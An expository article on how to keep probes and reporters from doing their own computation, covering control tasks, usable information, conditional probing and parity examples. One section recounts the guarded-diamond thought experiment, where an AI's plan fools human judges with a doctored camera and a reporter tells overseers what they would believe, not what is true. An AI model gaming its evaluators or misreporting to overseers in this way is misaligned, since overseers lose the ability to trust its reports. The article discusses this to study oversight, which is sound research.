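# Keeping Probes and Reporters from Doing Their Own Computation: Control Tasks, Description Length, Information Bottlenecks and Noise

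## Probes, reporters and the information theory behind them

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from the internal activity of a larger neural network. The property might be a word's part of speech, the truth of a sentence or the presence of a bug in a program. Neural networks learn their internal steps from data, so nobody knows in advance what information those steps contain. Training a probe to look for it takes little compute. If the probe can predict the property from the network's internal activity, that activity plausibly contains information about the property. A reporter is a similar component, trained to answer questions about the information in the larger model.

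Probes and reporters both learn from examples, so they may learn to solve the problem themselves. A probe that labels parts of speech correctly may be reading them from the network, or it may have learned enough grammar from its training labels to work them out. Since about 2019, researchers have proposed ways to detect or limit this: control tasks with random labels, counting the bits needed to describe what the probe learns, narrow or noisy channels between the network and the probe, and limits on what a reporter may compute. Evaluating these methods requires a little background on networks and information theory.

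### Activations and probes

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights that the network learned in training, and hands a new list to the next layer. These lists are the network's activations, or its representation of the input. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own running list, and each layer adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying network internals, write the step as

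hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where hₗ is the list after layer l. Attn is the attention step, which brings in information from other tokens. MLP is a small network that transforms h′ₗ, the sum of the first two terms.

Anyone who wants to probe such a network runs it on a set of inputs, saves the activations at some layer and trains a separate model on them. The network itself, the base model, stays frozen: its weights do not change, and nothing the probe learns flows back into it. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached linear classifiers to image networks in this way and compared them to thermometers, which take readings at many points without disturbing what they measure. Their probe is

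p(y | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations, W is a table with one row of weights per possible label, and b is a list with one offset per label. Wh + b gives each label a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, a penalty for giving the right label a low probability. For a linear probe this problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

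A linear probe can only weigh the numbers it receives and add them up. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also trained probes with one hidden layer:

p(y | h) = softmax(W₂ max(0, W₁h))

W₁ produces a list of intermediate numbers, the hidden units. The max sets the negative ones to zero, and W₂ scores the labels from what remains. The zeroing step lets the probe respond to combinations that no linear probe can detect, such as exactly one of two features being present. The probe can also store far more information because it has more weights. With 45 labels and activations of 1,000 numbers, a linear probe has about 45,000 weights, while a probe with 1,000 hidden units, Hewitt and Liang's default, has a little over a million.

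Researchers score a probe by its accuracy on inputs held out of its training. They can then detect a probe that has merely memorized its training examples, but not one that has learned something reusable. This happens easily in part-of-speech tagging, where the task is to label every word in a sentence as a singular noun, a plural noun, a base-form verb and so on. Hewitt and Liang used the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, a body of hand-annotated English text, and the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. On ELMo's first layer, their linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly, and their probe with one hidden layer tagged 97.3% correctly.

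A probe can predict parts of speech accurately from ELMo's activations even if ELMo doesn't sort words by part of speech. For example, "flour" can be a verb, as in "flour the tin", but it is nearly always a noun. The probe may detect something in the activations that marks the word as a noun in a particular sentence, or it may only identify the word and output the tag that "flour" had in the training labels. Held-out sentences consist mostly of words that appeared in training, so memorized tags work on them too. The textbook chapter *Part-of-Speech Tagging* (2011) reports that in 1993 Charniak and colleagues got 90% of tags right by giving every word its most common tag.

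Hewitt and Liang also ran their probes on a network that kept ELMo's vectors for single words but had random weights in the later layers, which mix in context. The linear probe still reached 96.3% accuracy, and the probe with a hidden layer reached 97.1%. ELMo may well represent parts of speech, but a probe's 97% accuracy on ELMo is poor evidence of this when a probe does nearly as well on a network that has learned nothing about how words behave in sentences. Hewitt and Liang therefore proposed comparing a probe to a craftsperson, whose product depends on skill as well as materials, rather than to a thermometer. Hewitt's companion post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, points out that nobody says a camera has learned to classify images just because a network trained on its pictures can do so.

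Even a probe that does almost no computation of its own can succeed on a property that plays no part in the base model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold leftover information that no later layer uses.

### Reporters and the guarded diamond

Researchers can check a part-of-speech probe against labels they trust, but for some questions about what a model knows, nobody has such labels. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, presents a thought experiment about this case.

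An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its core is a predictor that takes the camera feed so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many action sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good to human judges. The judges rely on the video because most sequences are far too complicated for them to follow. Suppose one sequence ends with a thief taking the diamond and doctoring the camera so that it still shows a diamond. The predicted video would look perfect, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must have accounted for the tampering somewhere in its activations. Adding cameras would help only until the search found a plan that tampered with those too.

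Christiano and colleagues instead add a reporter, a second output attached to the predictor's internal computation, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People supply the training answers, so the training scenarios must be ones people can judge. In these scenarios, a weak AI operates the vault, and any tampering it attempts is obvious. They hope that a reporter that learns to answer correctly here will also answer correctly in scenarios people can't judge.

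At least two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator answers from what the base model represents about the world. Christiano and colleagues imagine a base model, the predictor, that tracks what occupies every position (x, y, z) in space, while people think in coarser terms, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, in the robber's pack or out of the country. The direct translator searches the positions for the diamond and converts the result into these human terms. The human simulator answers with what a human would believe from the visible evidence. It takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and runs its own model of human reasoning on them.

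Both reporters answer yes when the diamond is in plain view on its pedestal, and no when the camera shows a thief taking it. They give different answers only when the evidence is misleading. If the diamond is gone but a doctored camera still shows it in place, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. The training set can't include such a case with the correct label, because the people labelling it would also answer yes. The two reporters therefore have the same loss on a training set without labelling errors. If the labellers do make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them. The human simulator is much like the probe that has stored "flour" as a noun, in that its own computation gives the right answer on nearly everything that anyone can check.

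Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. They count an answer as honest if it is the most probable one under the system's own model of the world. They rename the human simulator the evaluation simulator, because the evaluator need not be human. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that are regular enough to learn, every system that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

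That last theorem shows only that the bad outcome is possible, not how likely it is. It also assumes that the training method does not favor any of the systems that perform optimally in training over the others. It therefore doesn't cover methods that favor some reporters for reasons other than their answers, and researchers have proposed restrictions on reporters to try to create such a preference. Friedl and colleagues further assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which removes the translation step that made the direct translator complicated. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a different approach, which is to train a language model under many stated levels of oversight quality and then condition it in deployment on an ideal evaluator, relying on the model to extrapolate as hoped.

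### Measuring information in bits

Several of the methods put a number on what a probe receives or learns, and the number is in bits. Claude Shannon supplied the basic measure in 1948, in the *Mathematical Theory of Communication*. The entropy of a variable Y is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where the sum runs over the possible values y. It measures how uncertain the outcome is before anyone sees it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time has 0.286 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has none. With n outcomes the maximum is log₂ n, when all are equally likely, so a set of 45 tags can carry at most 5.49 bits per word. Real text carries less, because some tags are much commoner than others.

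Predictions made with the wrong probabilities cost extra. Charge a predictor log₂(1/q) bits each time something happens to which it gave probability q. Its average charge is the cross-entropy. If it gives heads a probability of 3/4, it pays 0.415 bits for heads and 2 bits for tails, and with a fair coin that averages 1.21 bits. The excess over the coin's entropy, 0.21 bits, is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence of the predictor's probabilities q from the true ones p:

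D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂(p(y)/q(y))

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. Since cross-entropy is also the loss that probes minimise, a probe's loss is a number of bits per label. (Software usually takes natural logarithms, which only changes the unit.)

Next, let someone toss a fair coin out of sight and announce the result through a channel that flips it 5% of the time. Before the announcement, a listener's uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards the listener can be 95% sure, which leaves 0.286 bits. The reduction is the mutual information between the announcement X and the coin Y:

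I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) = 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits

The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Suppose Y is a fair coin flip and X is an announcement of the result that is right 95% of the time, whether the coin lands heads or tails. About 0.286 bits of uncertainty remain, so the announcement delivers only about 0.714 of the available bit. This amount is the mutual information between X and Y. It is also a KL divergence, which compares the actual joint probabilities of X and Y with what they would be if X and Y were independent. Independent fair coins would agree half the time, while X and Y agree 95% of the time, and the KL formula also gives about 0.714 bits.

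In a probing experiment Y is the label and X the activations, perhaps thousands of real numbers, and nobody can compute their mutual information directly. A probe puts a floor under it. Imagine a probe on the noisy coin that has learned to trust the announcement 99% of the time when 95% would be right. Its cross-entropy is 0.346 bits, made up of the 0.286 that nothing could remove and 0.060 of KL divergence for overconfidence. Subtracting 0.346 from the coin's 1 bit gives 0.654, which is below the true 0.714. Because KL divergence is never negative, the same holds for any probe:

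H(Y) − cross-entropy ≤ I(X; Y)

This works only with the cross-entropy expected on fresh data. A probe with enough weights can bring its loss on the training labels close to zero even when those labels are random, and the subtraction would then count what the probe had memorised as information in the activations.

The last tool is the data processing inequality. Processing a signal never adds information about its source, so if Y influences Z only through X, then I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X). If the noisy announcement passes through a second channel that also flips it 5% of the time, some flips cancel and the final message is wrong 9.5% of the time. It carries 0.547 bits about the coin, compared with 0.714 for the first announcement. Further processing of the final message cannot recover the lost information.

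A network is a chain of this kind, because each layer depends on the input only through the layer before it. A late layer's activations, taken together, therefore cannot hold more information about a label than an early layer's, or than the raw input. (One token's activations can gain information, because attention brings it in from other tokens.) Yet Alain and Bengio found that linear probes did better on later layers. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe's error in naming the pictured object fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Some of this improvement occurs even without training. In a small network for handwritten digits, layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

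Alain and Bengio's explanation is that layers rearrange information into a form that a simple classifier can use. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of raw bytes. The printout holds more information, but a person could recognise the danger in time only from the photograph. The data processing inequality also applies to the probe. Its output depends on the input only through the activations, so it cannot carry more information about a held-out label than they do. This limit is the same whether the probe reads a tag already present in the activations or looks up the word in a memorised table, because mutual information does not measure the computation needed to extract the information.

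## Reading an answer out versus computing it

Because mutual information ignores the work of extraction, a very general argument can explain away almost any probe's success. It has three premises:

1. The activations preserve the input, so that different inputs always produce different activations.
2. The label is a function of the input.
3. The probe is expressive enough to get from the activations to the label, and it has enough training data to learn how.

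If all three hold, the probe can predict the label regardless of what the base model has computed, because it could in effect recover the input from the activations and solve the task from scratch. A researcher could then learn about the task and the probe from high accuracy, but nothing about the base model.

### Testing the premises

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a decoder-only transformer, the left-to-right kind behind most chatbots, almost surely gives any two different prompts different activations at the last token. This supports the first premise, which would otherwise look doubtful for a transformer because several of its steps seem to destroy information. Normalisation, for example, rescales every list of numbers to a standard size, so two lists that differ only in size come out the same.

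In the proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals a power series around every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different activations. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving the prompts identical activations, and training by gradient descent does not lead to such weights either.

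The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but real computers round. So Nikolaou and colleagues also compared all 5 billion or so pairs of 100,000 prompts in several models, and found no collisions. The closest pair in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart, a thousand times their threshold for a collision. Coarsely rounded versions of the models had no collisions either. The premise would fail if someone gave two tokens exactly the same starting vector, or if noise were larger than the gaps between activations.

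They then recovered prompts from activations. Their algorithm works from left to right, running the model on candidate tokens at each position and keeping the one whose activations match the observed ones. On GPT-2 Small it recovered all of 100 20-token prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average. However, it needs the activations at every position and uses the base model to check each guess, and a probe has neither. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes recovery as a problem with one correct answer that is difficult to compute efficiently.

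The premise also covers only the input that can affect a token's activations. In "flour the tin", a left-to-right model has not yet processed "the tin" when it computes its activations for "flour". If the tag depends on those later words, the activations at "flour" are not enough to determine it.

The second premise is roughly true of parts of speech, since a full sentence usually determines the tag. It doesn't have to hold exactly, because if annotators disagree at random, the probe can still match the best prediction anyone could make from the sentence. For questions of fact, the premise holds only in a weak sense. A complete table of sentences and truth values would list "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true, but nobody can work that out from the words alone. If a probe classifies new sentences of this kind correctly and its training labels didn't supply the facts, the base model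 probably did.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise. Expressiveness is easy to achieve, since a classic theorem shows that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs if it has enough hidden units. Whether training will find that function is a separate question, and a small artificial example shows the difference.

### The parity example

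Suppose that in representation A, a base model's activations at some layer are 20 independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is their parity, that is, whether the number of ones is odd. Representation B has the same 20 bits plus one more unit, which contains their parity. The base model has already computed the label in B, but has done none of that computation in A.

The mutual information between the activations and the label is 1 bit in both cases. The parity has an entropy of 1 bit because odd and even are equally likely, and the 20 bits fully determine it.

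A linear probe separates the two at once. On B it puts all its weight on the extra unit and scores 100%. On A it scores 50%. Each bit on its own is useless, since the parity is odd half the time whatever that bit's value, and the same goes for any group of up to 19 bits. The cross-entropy that the probe minimises is therefore lowest when every weight is zero, and training leaves the probe guessing. (Someone who set the weights by hand could do a little better. Exactly 10 of the bits are ones in 17.6% of strings, and the rule "even if there are at least 10 ones, otherwise odd" is right 58.8% of the time.)

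The example with bits is artificial, but trained models can have representations like B. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports on small models trained to compute parity. At the transformer's third layer, a linear probe read the parity with 99.93% accuracy, and a probe with a hidden layer reached 99.95%. The hidden layer added almost nothing because the base model had already computed the parity.

*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) studies the case of a more powerful probe on A. Even a small probe is expressive enough, since a network with a single hidden layer of 21 units can compute the parity of 20 bits exactly. Parity depends only on the number of ones, and 21 units are enough to draw a zigzag line that is high at odd counts and low at even ones.

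Such a probe may still be hard to train. Shoshani and Shamir proved that gradient descent with random perturbations, started from ordinary Gaussian random weights, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of bits before it does noticeably better than guessing. From nearly every starting point, the slope of the loss is too small to guide training, so the weights wander. The proof requires inputs of at least 30 bits, or several hundred with ordinary settings, so it only suggests that training might be difficult with 20 bits. There are only 1,048,576 possible 20-bit strings, and a large probe that had seen most of them could store the answers.

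The failure also depends on details that have little to do with the probe's size. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) found that gradient descent learns the parity of all the bits efficiently if each starting weight is randomly set to one of two opposite values, but fails if they add enough Gaussian noise to those weights. Shoshani and Shamir note that a different learning method, Gaussian elimination (the way of solving simultaneous equations taught in school), can find which bits matter from about as many labelled strings as there are bits.

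The third premise must therefore also state that the training procedure finds the function. With that addition, the argument is sound. This is awkward for researchers, because a sufficiently capable probe can score 100% on both A and B, while a weaker one can fail on A even though A holds all the information there is.

### The dispute over mutual information

One response is to accept the argument and give up the distinction. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and a representation R. They assume, as Nikolaou and colleagues later proved for decoder-only models, that no two sentences share the same activations. If S is the sentence and R stands for all its activations, then

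I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S)

The first inequality is the data processing inequality, which applies because the model computes R from S. The second applies the same inequality in the other direction, because an inverse function recovers S from R. The two quantities are therefore equal, so researchers know before they train any probe that the activations hold exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does.

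It follows that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, because every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information and the most accurate one gives the tightest bound. It also follows that asking whether the activations encode the property or the probe has learned the task poses, in Pimentel and colleagues' words, "a false dichotomy", because a probe can learn the task from the activations only if they contain the information.

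Pimentel and colleagues' experiments nevertheless gave them reason for doubt. They trained large probes for part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages on BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, and compared them with probes on fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In English, the tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The BERT probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the fastText probe left 0.39. But BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages, and in Basque it did worse than fastText by 0.06 bits. BERT's activations can't truly contain less information about the tags than fastText's vectors, because the activations determine the word and the word determines its fastText vector. The probes had too little data to extract all the information in BERT's activations. Pimentel and colleagues took this as a sign that the field needs a rigorous measure of how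 easily a probe can extract information, but they did not offer one.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction with the same mathematics. They rearrange the definition of cross-entropy into

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p‖q)

where p is the true distribution of labels given the activations and q is the probe's prediction. H(T) is fixed by the task. A low loss can therefore have two causes. The activations may be informative, which makes I(T; R) large, or the probe may match the true distribution closely, which makes the KL term small. They identify the first cause with a representation rich in knowledge and the second with a probe that has learned the task.

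The decomposition is correct, but the parity example casts doubt on the labels given to its terms. H(T) and I(T; R) are both 1 bit on A and on B, so they cancel, and the loss equals the KL term. For a linear probe, that term is 1 bit on A and zero on B. The whole difference between the two representations therefore falls in the term that is supposed to describe the probe, even though both probes are linear and only the activations differ. A larger probe that computed the parity from A would have a KL term of zero, like the linear probe that copies it from B. A small KL term therefore indicates that the probe's predictions are good, but not how much computation the probe did to make them.

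Zhu and Rudzicz also compared two criteria for choosing a probe. One is selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on randomly assigned labels. The other is the gain in information over a randomised representation, adapted from Pimentel and colleagues. Each has an error consisting of two KL terms that nobody can compute. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz describe this as high agreement because scoring the same criterion by accuracy and by cross-entropy gives correlations of only 0.06 to 0.18. Correlations that low could just as well mean that all these scores are mostly noise.

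Pimentel and colleagues are right that mutual information cannot capture the distinction, and Zhu and Rudzicz are right that a probe's loss mixes two quantities, but neither result gives a researcher a way to tell A from B. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reach what seems to be a better conclusion, that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. A function that assigned every sentence its own serial number would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's activations do, yet nobody would say that the serial numbers represent grammar.

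### Usable information

If unlimited computation is the source of the trouble, the natural remedy is to limit it in the definition. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, do this. They first fix a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f turns an input x into probabilities for the label. The remaining uncertainty about Y, for someone who knows X but may only use predictors from V, is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach:

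H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

Here "inf" is the greatest lower bound, which the family may approach without reaching, and E is the average over inputs and labels. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The only condition on the family V is that its predictors can ignore the input, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

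For the parity example, let V be the linear probes. Without any input, the best prediction is 50–50, which has a loss of 1 bit. The best linear probe on A also has a loss of 1 bit, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. On B, increasing a linear probe's weight on the parity unit brings its loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

A base model that turned A into B would thus raise the usable information from 0 to 1 without changing the mutual information. The data processing inequality does not apply to usable information, which Xu and colleagues consider an advantage. Their example is an intercepted message in a code that a computer could in principle break. The encrypted text and the plain text have the same mutual information with the message's topic, but someone who can only read can learn the topic only from the plain text, so decryption creates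 usable information for that reader. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) starts from the same observation and proposes a newer measure of the structure that an observer with limited computation can learn from data.

Alain and Bengio's finding that linear probes do better on later layers is a rise in usable information of this kind. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, examined a speech model with 24 layers and found that a linear probe identified spoken words best from the middle layers. They then used the rest of the network as the probe, retraining all the layers above the one they were examining, and got higher estimates of information than with the linear probe. So the early layers held the information about the words in a form that a linear probe could not use.

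Usable information is defined by the best predictor in the family V, whether or not training would find it. If V is the set of networks with one hidden layer of 21 units, A has 1 bit of usable information, the same as B, because one of those networks computes the parity exactly. Shoshani and Shamir's result suggests that training may never find that network. The measure also makes the answer to the original question depend on the choice of V, since A and B differ as much as possible in usable information under linear probes but have the same amount under slightly larger ones.

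Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, try to derive the choice of probe family from a principle. If two models always produce identical output scores, their final-layer activations can still differ, but under mild conditions only by an affine map that mixes and shifts the numbers reversibly. If a probe family could find a property in one model but not the other, its results would depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Lee and Kondor therefore require that such a map never takes a probe outside the family. They also require the family to be finite-dimensional, which keeps the probes simple. They prove that the only families of scoring functions that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, with linear probes as the degree-1 case.

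This narrows the options, but the theorem does not specify which degree to use. In one of their tests, on agreement between tokens, a restricted kind of degree-2 probe beat linear probes by 17 to 20 percentage points on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. For parity, the choice of degree determines the result. With bits written as +1 and −1, the parity of 20 bits is the product of all 20, and it has no correlation with the product of any smaller set of them. Polynomial probes therefore find 0 bits in A up to degree 19 and 1 bit at degree 20. Few people would call a degree-20 probe shallow, because a general polynomial of that degree in 20 variables has about 138 billion coefficients.

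Testing what the activations do, instead of what they contain, does not avoid the choice. In causal abstraction, which is one such test, researchers propose an algorithm, match its variables to parts of the activations, and check whether changing those parts alters the model's output as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the lossless-encoding argument applies here too. If the map between activations and variables can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. For the task of working out which person in a sentence receives something, they found maps that fitted perfectly on language models with random weights, even though those models could not do the task.

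Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade the complexity of the map against its accuracy. But they observed that simpler maps became sufficient as training went on, so the complexity of the simplest sufficient map seems to carry information about the base model, even if nobody can say how much complexity to allow.

### Subtracting a baseline

Usable information depends on everything in the activations that bears on the label, including what was already easy to get from the raw input. A part-of-speech probe, for example, mostly needs the word's identity. Researchers often correct for this by training a second probe on a baseline, such as context-free word vectors, and subtracting its score. Hewitt and colleagues point out that the difference can be negative even when the activations contain exactly what context contributes. This would happen if the activations held the tags of ambiguous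 words like "flour" and nothing about other words. Because most words are unambiguous, a probe on these activations would do worse than a probe on the word vectors.

Conditional probing corrects for this by giving the baseline to both probes. The first probe receives the baseline and the activations side by side. The second receives the baseline and a row of zeros. The difference in their performance, measured in cross-entropy, estimates

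I_V(R → Y | baseline) = H_V(Y | baseline) − H_V(Y | baseline, R)

which is the usable information that the activations R add to the baseline. The activations lose nothing for lacking what the baseline already supplies.

Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to ELMo and to RoBERTa, a transformer of the same type as BERT, using linear probes and each model's input layer as the baseline. By simple subtraction, ELMo's first contextual layer held 0.20 bits of information about coarse part-of-speech tags beyond the input layer, and its second held 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline came from the second layer retaining less information about the word itself. In RoBERTa, the part-of-speech information missing from the input layer persisted well into the later layers. Conditioning did not change the pattern for named entities or sentence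 sentiment.

In the parity example, the natural baseline is the 20 bits. With linear probes, B adds 1 bit to that baseline and A adds nothing. This is close to what a researcher wants to know, because it counts only what the base model has made available beyond its input. But the result holds only for the chosen family of probes. A probe that can compute parity gets the full bit from the baseline, so B adds nothing either. Hewitt and colleagues say that the choice of family must come from outside the theory, as a hypothesis about how a model encodes its information, and they deliberately do not name a correct one. Their measure also does not account for how many labelled examples the probe needs.

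A positive result also doesn't show where the information came from. Network layers with random weights still mix information from neighbouring words into each token's activations, and this alone could make some context usable. To credit the base model's training, a researcher would need to run the same comparison on an untrained copy.

### Giving the probe the base model's own architecture

The base model's architecture can be a reason to choose one probe family over another. If the question is whether the model could use some information, the relevant limit is what its next component can compute. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes that a probe should have exactly the same architecture as the component that receives the activations. By this time Pimentel's group had accepted that probing makes sense only with some constraint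 on the probe. The principle also gives a reason to use linear probes, at least on the last layer, because the next step in a language model is linear.

They tested it on attention heads, the components that bring information from one token to another, and on grammar. A dependency tree links every word in a sentence to the word it depends on, as an adjective depends on its noun. An attention head computes a weight wᵢⱼ for every pair of words i and j. The probe is a fresh attention head with random starting weights, and it gives each possible tree the probability

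q(tree | R) = (product of wᵢⱼ over the links in the tree) / (sum of the same product over all possible trees)

Training adjusts the head to assign high probability to the correct trees. The lowest cross-entropy it reaches gives an estimate of the usable information for the family of all attention heads.

Pimentel and colleagues estimated that an English sentence carries an average of 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe extracted 28.0 of those bits, or 90%, from BERT's seventh layer. It extracted 27.7 bits from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, two related models. It did far worse on an untrained model of the same design, so it could not have built the trees from the words itself. Training must have put the activations into a form that an attention head can use. A more restricted probe, of the kind earlier researchers favoured, extracted only 23 bits, which suggests that they had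 underestimated how much information the models could use.

But when Pimentel and colleagues put the actual weights of BERT's trained attention heads into the same formula, no single head produced anything that closely resembled the correct trees. Several heads might each produce part of the tree. In any case, the probe's score is only an upper limit. Pimentel and colleagues say explicitly that it measures how much a component could extract. They consider how much it does extract the more interesting question, and they do not know how far apart the two amounts are.

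When the principle is applied to parity, the answer depends on the next layer. If that layer is linear, it can use the parity in B but not in A. If it is a network with a few dozen hidden units, it could compute the parity from A with the right weights, so the two representations count as equal again. This is a reasonable way to judge what the next layer could do, but it doesn't show which representation already contains the result.

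### Three separate limits

These proposals all restrict the family of probes, but they may limit how many bits a probe receives from the activations, how many bits it learns from its training labels, or how many steps of computation it carries out. In the parity example, at least four different probes predict the label perfectly, and a probe that is small in one of these ways is not always small in the others.

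| Probe | Bits it reads from the activations | Bits it learns from labels | Steps for each prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the parity unit in B | 1 | 4.4 (which of 21 units to copy) | 1 |
| Fixed program, written by a person, that finds the parity of all 20 bits in A | 20 | 0 | 19 |
| Learns which of the bits in A to include, then finds their parity | 20 | 20 | up to 19 |
| Stores the answer for every string in A | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 look-up |

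Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, offer one way to think about the bits learned from labels, the least familiar of the three. They treat the probe as a learner with a prior and measure how much information it can extract after a given number of labelled examples. With no examples, this is zero. As the number of examples grows without limit, it approaches the mutual information if the probe's hypotheses include the true one, and the usable information otherwise. Between these limits, processing can increase the information extracted, because the probe may then need fewer examples.

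The third probe in the table is a learner of this sort. It starts with 2²⁰ equally likely subsets of the bits, so the labels must supply 20 bits of information to single one out. After 10 labelled strings, it can predict the labels of only about one new string in a thousand, those that are combinations of the labelled strings, and its accuracy on the rest is still 50%. After about 25, it can nearly always predict the label of every string. The second probe does the same computation on the same input, but it needs no labels because a person specified in advance which bits to include.

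Limiting one of these quantities does not limit the other two. Suppose a researcher allows only 1 bit to pass from A to the probe, and trains an encoder in front of this channel together with the probe behind it. The encoder can compute the parity and send it through. The probe then receives only 1 bit, but producing that bit may have taken 19 steps of computation and 20 bits of learning.

A limit on what the probe learns from labels has a different weakness, because it doesn't limit how much the probe computes. The fixed program learns nothing and still computes the whole answer. A human simulator could also satisfy the limit. If a reporter already contains a general model of human reasoning, it may need very few training examples to learn to apply that model to the video, however much computation the model then performs.

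Limiting the number of computation steps does not prevent memorising. The table of stored answers uses a single look-up for each prediction, but filling it takes over a million bits of labels. Hewitt and Liang's linear tagging probe is a milder case. It computes only one weighted sum for each tag, but its tens of thousands of weights can store facts about individual words.

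## Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang test how much a probe can learn from its labels by training it on a control task, which has the same inputs and possible answers as the real task, but random labels that have nothing to do with the base model. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising, as in the earlier example of a probe that stores "flour" as a noun.

### Building a control task

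For part-of-speech tagging, the construction has four steps:

1. List the word types in the corpus. A type is a distinct word, such as "flour", however often it occurs.
2. Draw one random tag for each type from the 45, with the probabilities that the tags have in real text.
3. Apply that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "flour" draws the tag for past-tense verbs, it counts as a past-tense verb in "a bag of flour" and in "flour the tin".
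4. Train a fresh probe of the same design on these labels, and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.

The base model can't have learned the random tags, because they have no connection to language. The probe can learn them by identifying each word and storing its tag. This test requires each word to keep the same tag everywhere. If every occurrence got its own random tag, a large probe could still memorise the training set, but its accuracy on held-out sentences would stay at chance and wouldn't measure how much it can memorise.

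A probe can only guess the random tag of a word that never occurred in training, so control accuracy has a ceiling:

ceiling = s + (1 − s)c

Here s is the share of test words whose type occurred in the training sentences, and c is the accuracy of guessing on the rest. If s were 97% and guesses on the rest were right 13% of the time, the ceiling would be 97.4%.

Hewitt and Liang look for probes with both high accuracy and high selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They want both because such a probe does well on the real task despite having little ability to memorise.

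### Results on ELMo

In Hewitt and Liang's 2019 experiments on ELMo's first layer, adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raised accuracy on real part-of-speech tags by only 0.1 points. Accuracy on random tags rose from 71.2% to 92.8%, so selectivity fell from 26.0 to 4.5 points. The larger probe had the capacity to memorise most of the real tags, though this doesn't prove that it did. Its 0.1-point advantage is therefore poor evidence that ELMo encodes some parts of speech in a way that only a nonlinear probe can read.

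Hewitt and Liang ran a second pair of tasks on grammatical structure. For each word, the probe must pick out the word in the same sentence that it depends on. The simplest probe here is bilinear. It gives each candidate word j a score for being the parent of word i,

score(j) = hⱼᵀ A hᵢ + b

where A is a learned table of weights, and a softmax runs over all the words in the sentence. Random parents would make no sense, because sentences differ in length. The control task instead assigns each word type one of three rules at random: always point to yourself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

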